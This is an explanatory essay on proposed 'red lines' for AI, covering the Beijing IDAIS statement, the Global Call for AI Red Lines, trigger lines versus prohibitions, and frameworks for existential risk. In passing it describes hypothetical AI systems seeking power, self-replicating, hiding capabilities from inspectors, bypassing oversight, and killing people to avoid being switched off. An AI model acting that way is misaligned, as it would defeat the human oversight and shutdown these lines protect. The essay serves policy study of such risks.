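# Red lines against existential risk from AI: what they can and cannot constrain

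## What a red line for AI is and who has proposed one

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must not cross, whatever the benefit. The best-known proposals date from 2024 and 2025. The people who made them mainly want to prevent irreversible harms. The worst of these fall under existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its prospects.

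The idea has precedents in arms control. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review of methods for estimating the dangers of AI.

Red lines can restrict how people use AI or how AI systems behave. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), a short piece by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, gives a surveillance example of each. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI to analyse video footage. A red line on behaviour would forbid an AI system from spying through webcams, even when spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. The law usually punishes human misuse after it happens, but for machine behaviour, regulators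 can also impose design requirements before anyone switches the system on.

### Prohibitions and trigger lines

Many documents use "red line" for both prohibitions and trigger lines. Crossing a trigger line is not forbidden, but it obliges someone to act, for instance by adding safeguards or halting development.

Under the first article of a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states that joined would not develop or deploy superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability in nearly all domains) "by any means", and would prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. The article lists no safeguard that would lift this prohibition.

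The promises that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are an example of a trigger line. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Because of the qualification "unless adequately mitigated", a company doesn't break its promise if its model is dangerous enough to reach the threshold. It must reduce the risk, and it must refrain from developing or deploying the model only if it cannot. The company itself assesses whether it has reduced the risk enough.

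Even careful writers mix the two meanings. The web page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign described below, defines red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", but it also counts an OpenAI rule as a red line already in operation. That rule requires the company to halt development of a model with a critical level of skill at cyberattack until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, treats red lines as thresholds that trigger large responses from developers or governments. Jackson and colleagues describe bans and thresholds separately, but then use "red lines" for both the AI Act's outright bans and a Californian law that mainly obliges developers to assess and report catastrophic risks.

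When a model reaches the limit set by a prohibition, a violation has already happened. Reaching a trigger line instead starts a procedure, and whether anyone has done wrong depends on how they carry it out. A government that mistakes a trigger line for a prohibition will expect development to stop at the limit, when reaching it only starts a review.

### The technical vocabulary

Most of the proposals concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems, such as those behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. California's SB 53 instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations,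 as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

That figure measures training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A developer can work out this number before training ends, but it is harder to predict what the model will be able to do. Finding that out requires a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a computer network without help.

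An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that agents' errors are more harmful because people have less chance to intervene in time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

Many red lines are meant to prevent recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. It could lead to loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace important AI systems. At a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, participants worried that if capabilities suddenly outpaced oversight, regulators might have no time for the kind of safety checks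 they require in aviation or energy. They also said that AI systems were already helping to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on the process would look arbitrary. Both points come from *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a record of the discussion by the non-profit The Future Society.

### The Beijing statement

The first of the two founding texts is a statement from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They discussed technical and regulatory questions and agreed on the statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The newsletter *AI Safety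 in China #13* counted 24 signatories. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines, and describes the list as open to additions:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should have the ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
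- Power seeking: no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
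- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Enforcing the other red lines depends on the one against deception. An inspector has to judge whether a system can copy itself by how the system behaves under inspection, so if a system can reliably hide its abilities, every other check is useless.

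As worded, the lines forbid different kinds of things. The line on power seeking forbids actions. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, read literally, forbid abilities, so a system able to copy itself would cross the line even if it never did so. The line on weapons forbids an effect on other people's abilities, which depends partly on who those people are and what they already know.

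The signatories also sketched how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their domestic rules fell short. Developers and public funders would put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. Scientists would develop tests for each line before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing it.

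Later dialogues addressed parts of this programme. The fifth, in London, produced a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Beijing statement came from a small circle of specialists, while the Global Call, eighteen months later, was a public campaign aimed at governments. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

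The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The individuals included nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, two of whom were the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. Some signatories, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, worked at companies that any agreement would have to bind. More than 300 individuals and 90 organisations have since signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

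The text asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers themselves hoped only that, by then, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing states would issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. Even if this plan had succeeded, talks might only just have begun by the text's deadline for working limits. States have reached no international agreement on red lines, and in late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave them another year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

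The Global Call's organisers leave the definition of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but offer examples that might win broad consent. The examples for human use include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, and on AI that poses as human. The examples for AI behaviour, which overlap with the Beijing list, are unauthorised self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign adds a "termination principle", which would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost meaningful control of it.

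Leaving the lines unspecified made it easier for a former president, a novelist and a security chief to sign the same statement, but it postponed the harder task of agreeing on specific limits. The organisers report that the same six areas of concern came up at every workshop they held after the launch: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle where the limit in each area should be. The Future Society reports that the specific lines discussed in London drew notable support but not full consensus.

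### Why forbid, and why ask for proof in advance

Governments manage most dangerous technologies case by case. They weigh benefits against harms, require precautions and punish those who cause damage. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the fullest argument for treating some AI risks differently. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, published this explainer alongside the Global Call.

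The explainer argues that fines, liability and prison terms may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A fine requires a functioning court and a culprit who still answers to it, and compensation requires survivors. Regulators also could not learn from such an accident and tighten the rules for next time. The explainer therefore says developers must show, with high confidence and before a system runs, that it will not cross the line. The Beijing signatories had asked for the same thing, suggesting rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would have developers demonstrate this to their national authorities.

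The model is nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before starting a reactor, even if no one yet knows how to design a plant that safe. On this view, the required level of safety for AI depends on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can achieve.

The explainer says that developers of many systems built on large language models probably cannot supply such proof. Developers often cannot trace why a model produces a given output. The models also learn by imitating what people have written, and people do many things that a red line would forbid. A low average failure rate is not enough because of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, that may be a good record for random use, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

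Applied strictly, the demand for proof in advance would keep many current systems off the market until their makers found a different way to build them. The explainer accepts this consequence, but many people would not. Jackson and colleagues stress that the harm from a capability depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves, which a flat ban ignores. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* feared that lines set too early would handicap beneficial development. Another, who had worked at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

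Case-by-case management is more discerning than a fixed rule, but it needs an estimate of the risk, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on how to produce one for AI. A regulator who cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million cannot tell whether a safeguard is adequate. When the harm is irreversible and the estimate is that poor, the case for a crude rule is stronger. This argument loses its force when the harm can be remedied. Courts can compensate the victim of an AI-assisted fraud, so a ban on machines that pose as humans has to rest on other grounds, such as the wrong done to the person deceived. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports fewer red lines than most of its proponents have proposed.

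### From a proposal to a working line

Drafters therefore start by deciding which existential catastrophe a line is meant to prevent. They then trace the steps by which AI could cause it, because a line is useful only if it interrupts one of them. They choose what to draw the line on, such as a capability, an amount of training compute or an estimated probability of harm, and look for wording that developers and inspectors will interpret the same way. They also have to place the line far enough ahead of the danger to leave time to act.

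Once a red line exists, someone has to test whether a model has crossed it. Developers face that question first, about lines they set themselves and under commercial pressure to continue. Legislatures can turn voluntary limits into law within their own borders. Internationally, states must agree on common lines, verify that other states comply, and decide how to respond to any that don't.

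## Deciding which existential risk a red line is meant to prevent

Whether a red line makes sense depends on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A ban on building superintelligence is an obvious response to the fear that one machine will seize power, but it would do much less to stop people from gradually handing their economies and governments over to ordinary AI systems. Writers on existential risk disagree about which danger matters more, and even about what would count as an existential catastrophe.

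### Scope, severity and duration

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), grades risks by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from one person to a region, the whole world, and all or almost all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk is at the top of both scales. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and a genocide is crushing but local, so neither qualifies.

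Bostrom explains why the top corner matters so much with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the biggest difference between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and human history could continue for a billion years. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then save a hundred million lives on average.

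Arithmetic like this can justify a limit that holds whatever the benefit, since no ordinary benefit is that large, but it can also count against a ban. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the highest level of productivity and control over nature it could achieve. He expects a civilisation at that level to be able to build superintelligent minds. A ban that nobody could ever lift, and that held back enough other technology, might therefore be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Drafters need to write in conditions for lifting the ban if they accept this definition, but not if they worry only about extinction.

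In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues split Bostrom's scope into two measures. Involvement is the share of humanity an event affects when it happens, and persistency is the time people need to return to normal. They rename severity "intensity", a term from Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks*. A risk is existential only if it reaches the maximum on all three measures.

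Separating involvement, intensity and persistency is useful because AI disasters could score very differently on each. A cyberattack that blacked out three continents would have enormous involvement and serious intensity, but low persistency if engineers could restart the grids within weeks. Parfit's 99% war comes close to the maximum on involvement and intensity, so whether it is existential depends on whether the survivors ever recover.

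A world that AI systems run permanently while keeping everyone comfortable is harder to score. Involvement and persistency are total, but intensity depends on what counts as harm. The score may be close to zero if only a drop in quality of life counts, but it is very high if the loss of humanity's power to shape its own future also counts. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a permanent loss of power is a catastrophe in itself.

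### Harm that AI causes and harm that surrounds it

Zeng and colleagues restrict their red lines to "AI-induced" risks, in which AI is the direct cause because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions. They set aside risks in which AI is merely "involved", and illustrate these with three invented cases:

- Negative causation: the world halts AI development and, for lack of advanced AI, succumbs to climate change, resource depletion and economic collapse.
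- Inactive involvement: a country that envies and fears its rivals' progress in AI launches nuclear strikes to stop it.
- Pseudo-active involvement: a psychopath asks an AI system to confirm his plan to destroy humanity, mistakes its neutral analysis for approval, and carries out the plan.

The exclusions are reasonable if the aim is a list of things that AI systems must not do. No restriction on a model's behaviour would have stopped the missiles. The psychopath's case is less clear, because an analysis detailed enough to confirm that his plan would work would probably also help him carry it out, and then the Beijing line against assisting weapon development might apply.

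A red line could itself cause the other two catastrophes. A ban that turns out to be too broad could lead to negative causation, and a badly designed ban could lead to a preventive war. Suppose two rival powers promise never to build superintelligence but agree on no inspections. Each believes that whoever breaks the promise first will dominate the other for good. A large new data centre then looks like evidence of cheating, and the agreement gives the more nervous government both a legal pretext for an attack and a reason to hurry. The danger is greater if the agreement relies on threats of attack to deter cheating.

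Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the worst disruptions may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from AI itself. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, a state could start a war over a superintelligence that nobody was close to building.

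One could reply that the country in Zeng and colleagues' scenario attacks out of envy and fear, without any red line, and that an agreement both sides could verify would make it less afraid. That is a good argument for verification. But it also means that two agreements forbidding exactly the same AI may differ greatly in how likely they are to start a war, depending largely on whether inspectors can check a suspicion before anyone acts on it. Although Zeng and colleagues leave AI-involved risks to future work, anyone drafting a red line between states has to consider them from the start.

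### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

Even among the risks that AI causes directly, some are much clearer targets for a ban than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

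Kasirzadeh's example of decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power to make more of them, which also makes it more capable, so it acquires further resources and becomes harder to stop. It may kill people to prevent them from switching it off. The catastrophe comes from a single system, so drafters can name building that system as the act to forbid. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

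Accumulative risk has no such source. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI application threatens humanity's existence. Fake news and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

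The Beijing red line on cyberattacks would cover the attack on the grids, but that attack only triggers the collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a society that is already fragile enough, and the next shock might be a bank failure or a drought. Forbidding the cyberattack would therefore delay a collapse but would not make society less fragile.

Her hypothesis does strengthen the case for some of the Global Call's other examples, such as bans on mass surveillance and on AI that poses as human. Each harm from these practices looks remediable on its own, but the harms could contribute to a collapse that can't be remedied. But almost any harmful use of AI could weaken society a little, so it is hard to know where to stop. Banning every such use would amount to general regulation of AI, which would require the cost-benefit analysis that red lines are supposed to avoid.

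Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread. But since economies recovered, it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

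For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would warn when the combined damage approached a critical threshold. In effect, she is proposing a trigger line on the state of society, though she doesn't say where to set it.

### Losing influence without a crisis

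In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, and even dictators depend on soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

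AI could remove that dependence step by step. Firms that replace workers with cheaper and faster AI outcompete firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets its tax revenue from AI companies has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their populations. Automated security forces would also make protest far less effective.

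People also can't count on one institution to correct another. If the state taxes AI to support unemployed workers, those workers will depend on a government over which they have lost most of their leverage. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer influence anything important. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use those resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, which answers the question left open by the intensity scale.

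It is hard to find anything in this process that a red line could forbid. The process can happen without a sudden advance in capabilities or scheming by machines, because people and institutions only need to follow their own incentives. Every AI system involved could do exactly what its owner asked and pass every capability evaluation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds no single agent or defining event in this kind of risk. It concludes that much of the work has to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

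Drafters could draw the line at an outcome, for instance by declaring that wages must never fall below 40% of national income. Statisticians could measure that share, but nobody in particular would violate the limit, because thousands of firms would each have legally replaced a few workers. The figure could still serve as a trigger line that obliged a government to respond.

Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing a slide towards catastrophe that meets no meaningful opposition and in which every feedback makes matters worse. This is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit et al. discuss protest and revolution at some length. But he is right that people have often resisted technologies, and a campaign for red lines is itself a form of resistance. Such a campaign has to succeed while people still have the leverage to enforce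 a rule.

### Lines on delegating particular decisions

The best reply to the problem of gradual disempowerment is that some acts of delegation matter much more than others, and an identifiable person or body decides on each of them. A law can forbid a government from letting AI order a nuclear launch, as the Global Call suggests, or convict a defendant. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience requires clear limits, enforceable governance frameworks* wants red lines to cover fully automated decisions in areas that require human judgment and due process.

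If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, the most valuable red lines protect the jobs in which people can restrain those in power by refusing to cooperate, starting with policing and the army. One rule specific enough to put into law would forbid automated forces from using violence against a crowd without an order from a human officer who is free to refuse. This would preserve a check on government even if most other work were automated.

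Kulveit and colleagues expect measures like these to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money or power people must give up to follow a rule, the more tempted they are to evade it. Countries that reject the rule may also outgrow those that accept it, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence.

Officials can also comply with a rule that a human must decide without contributing anything to the decision. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. An official who signed whatever the system recommended would still satisfy the rule. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) advise organisations to track how many of the parties able to settle a decision are still human, and to check whether they could restore human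 decision-making if they needed to. The second recommendation might offer a remedy if it became a stricter red line: no organisation may delegate a critical decision unless it keeps enough skilled staff to take the decision back. A ministry that dismissed everyone who understood the work would then break the rule even if a minister still signed each document.

Red lines on delegation can keep courts, armies and nuclear weapons under human control. They don't restrict ordinary business decisions, such as replacing accountants with software, and the economic part of the argument rests on the combined effect of those decisions.

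### Which routes to survival depend on a ban

Another way to choose the risk is to ask how humanity might survive, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do in *AI Survival Stories*. They examine the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which can happen in four main ways. A red line contributes something different to each.

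| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What a red line could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI | Nothing against this risk |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | The ban does all the work |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity | At most, more time for research |
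| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Lines against deceiving inspectors or resisting shutdown would help |

Only the cultural plateau depends on a ban. Cappelen and colleagues are thinking about thousands of years, so the ban has to be stable enough to last that long. Permitting today's systems while forbidding more powerful ones would preserve most of the benefits, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the boundary to be fuzzy. Banning all machine learning would be clearer, and banning all artificial computation would be more radical still. Each broader ban has a clearer boundary but places a heavier burden on everyone who has to obey it.

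Governments would also have to agree that the danger is real and give up the rewards of more capable AI. Even if every government did, each developer would still have a reason to keep building it, because the developer would keep most of the profit from success while everyone shared the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might overcome these obstacles, much as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. They describe a scenario in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. A narrow red line that prevented the first disaster could do the same hidden harm by removing the impetus for a ban.

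They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and there is little evidence that accidents lead to broad bans. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, yet it hasn't led to a general ban on the devices that cause it. After an AI accident, developers would be tempted to blame human error or fix one feature and carry on. A narrow red line is much more likely to save lives than its absence is to bring about a ban.

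The four stories also give a way to estimate how much a ban is worth. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a risk of 6.25%. Raising the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 90% would lower that risk to 1.25%, a drop of five percentage points. A pessimist who gives each story only a 10% chance gets a risk of about 66%. The same 40-point increase in the chance of a ban, from 10% to 50%, would lower that risk to about 36%, a drop of 29 points. People who trust alignment and oversight therefore have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban than people who expect both to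 fail. Much of the disagreement about red lines comes from this difference, which better drafting won't remove.

These figures depend on what counts as survival. For Cappelen and colleagues, humanity fails to survive if it is nearly extinct, or if people lose so much autonomy that they can no longer make meaningful choices. They count it as survival if AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives. Kulveit and colleagues would call that outcome an existential catastrophe.

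### Why the Global Call left out extinction

The organisers of the Global Call chose loss of control from among these risks. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the text cites experts' warnings that "meaningful human control" will become increasingly difficult in the coming years. The text also lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation, but never mentions extinction.

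The organisers explained the omission in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, their announcement on the online forum LessWrong, after a reader expressed disappointment. They wrote that they had hesitated for a long time, but that the word "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They also argued that loss of control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and said early signatories had told them that policymakers found it more concrete. Diplomats seem comfortable with the phrase. According to Segerie, one of the organisers, China told the UN Security Council that it was essential to keep AI under human control.

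Another reader objected that the campaign's examples didn't mention superintelligence either. Bans on weapons or self-replication might do little to restrain a system that surpassed humans as far as humans surpass animals, and avoiding the subject could make it seem unserious. An organiser answered that the line on self-improvement was meant to stop the precursors of such a system. The reader doubted that this would be enough, since a human who only approved an AI's research decisions might hardly slow the process down. Others defended the wording, saying that extinction is more speculative than loss of control and invites comparisons with science fiction.

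A later statement shows that a campaign can name superintelligence and still attract broad support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. The statement's conditions for lifting the ban also partly address Bostrom's worry about permanent stagnation. But the Global Call needed signatures from former heads of state and established organisations, and a mass petition's success doesn't show that they would have signed a blunter text.

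The organisers were right to aim at loss of control, because a red line has to take effect while people can still enforce it. But "human control" can mean several things. A signatory who fears a sudden takeover will want a ban on certain systems, while one who fears gradual disempowerment will want limits on what people delegate. A government may mean its own control. If its police and army consisted of obedient machines, it could truthfully say AI remained under human control, even though its citizens had lost their last means of resisting the government.

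## Deriving red lines from the steps that lead to catastrophe

After choosing which catastrophe to prevent, drafters still have to decide what to forbid. The Beijing signatories went straight to a list of red lines. Zeng and colleagues call that list "somewhat ad hoc" and instead derive red lines from a model of how an AI disaster unfolds, choosing lines that would interrupt it. They expect this to make the purpose of each line clear and to help drafters revise the lines as the technology changes.

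### Three phases and three aims

In the model's first phase, a triggering event sets off a critical failure in an AI system. The trigger may come from inside the system, from people or from the environment. In the second phase, the system fails by departing from its intended purpose and starting to harm people. In the third, the failure becomes so widespread and severe that it threatens human existence.

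Zeng and colleagues set an aim for each phase. Before anything goes wrong, developers should filter out the triggers most likely to cause a failure. They should monitor their systems in real time so they can contain a failure as soon as they detect it. They should also add fail-safes to lengthen the causal chain between failure and catastrophe, which gives people more time.

Suppose an AI system manages a national power grid and someone feeds it false readings. A filter is meant to reject them. If they got through and the system began cutting off cities, an alarm and a manual override would let engineers take over. If the engineers were slow, regional grids that automatically disconnect from one another would keep the blackout from spreading. If each barrier failed one time in ten, only one false reading in a thousand would black out the country. But that figure holds only if the barriers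 fail independently, and an intruder in the control room might disable all three.

Zeng and colleagues contrast red lines with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Asimov's laws describe how a robot behaves when it works properly, whereas a red line has to hold even when the system's values or reasoning have failed. A red line therefore depends on safeguards outside the system, such as monitors, access controls and a person with the authority to switch the system off.

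### The four proposed lines

Zeng and colleagues offer four lines as examples and admit gaps in each.

The oversight line prohibits AI from having the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight. It follows from the aim of reacting fast, since people can't contain a failure they don't know about. Zeng and colleagues treat it as the foundation for enforcing the other three lines. They intend it to keep people in control of "critical decisions". They don't define the term, but the other lines suggest that it includes decisions about infrastructure, mass actions and research. They concede that enforcement needs oversight methods that can handle complex systems and still let people understand what is going on.

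The mass-action line prohibits AI from helping anyone carry out actions that deliberately target large numbers of people without their consent, such as mass surveillance or manipulation. Its aim is to filter triggers, and the trigger here is a person's command. Zeng and colleagues give the example of someone who gains control of every self-driving car and uses them to cause chaos. They would allow exceptions that society approves through democratic processes or individual consent, but they don't say how to recognise approval. An elected government might claim consent for a surveillance programme it never mentioned to voters.

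Under the infrastructure line, AI must not change the operating rules of essential systems, including the internet, transport, energy, health care and finance, unless human operators authorise the change. This lengthens the causal chain to catastrophe, because a faulty system that can't rewrite the rules of a grid or a bank has fewer ways to turn a local failure into a widespread one. Zeng and colleagues expect the line to also limit cyberattacks, self-replication and runaway use of resources. They admit that formal rules always leave grey areas. For example, an AI system could gain enormous influence over the public through social media without breaking any rule of the internet.

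The research red line forbids AI from independently researching or developing technologies that seriously endanger humanity or have no clear benefit for human well-being. Weapons of mass destruction are the obvious case, but Zeng and colleagues also want to restrict research that only makes AI more capable. They acknowledge that someone has to specify which technologies count. They suggest allowing such research only if it is crucial for further AI development, with strict human oversight at every stage. That exception is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting self-improvement, because the research most crucial to further AI development is the kind that makes AI more capable.

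### How the lines map onto the Beijing list

Zeng and colleagues argue that their four lines can accommodate all five of the Beijing lines.

| Proposed line | Aim it serves | Beijing lines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | React fast to a failure | Deception; power seeking |
| Mass action | Filter triggers | None |
| Infrastructure | Lengthen the causal chain | Cyberattacks; power seeking, if government counts as infrastructure |
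| Research | None stated | Autonomous replication or improvement; assisting weapon development |

Only the mass-action red line is new. It covers surveillance and manipulation, which the Beijing signatories left out but the Global Call includes among its examples.

The research line is a poor substitute for the two Beijing lines that Zeng and colleagues map to it. A chatbot that teaches a terrorist to make a pathogen assists weapon development, but it does no independent research. The mass-action line might cover this case, although they don't map the weapons line to it. A system that copies itself to another server has replicated without researching anything. The infrastructure line would fit better, and their rationale for it mentions self-replication. Replacing the Beijing list with these four lines could lose two of its clearest prohibitions.

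The research line is also the only one that Zeng and colleagues don't derive from an aim. They derive the others only loosely. The aim of reacting fast supports a ban on bypassing oversight, but it would equally support requiring every system to have a working off switch, or requiring developers to keep trained staff on call. The three phases are more useful as a checklist for finding a phase that a set of lines doesn't address, though they don't determine what the missing line should be.

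### Capabilities, acts and slow harm

The oversight line, like the Beijing line on deception, forbids a capability, while the other three forbid acts. A developer can test for the capability before release, but a system crosses the infrastructure line only when it changes the rules.

Waiting for the act could be fatal when the harm is irreversible, which is a good reason to forbid the capability. But the capability to mislead comes largely from general skills. Zeng and colleagues mention theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. A liar needs this to see what a victim will accept, but a good teacher also needs it to see why a pupil is confused. A strict ban on the capability could therefore rule out a great deal of useful AI.

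"Beneficial" is no easier to define. A faster way to design proteins could produce both medicines and toxins, and the researchers may not know which will matter more. If developers judge the benefit of their own projects, they will almost always find some.

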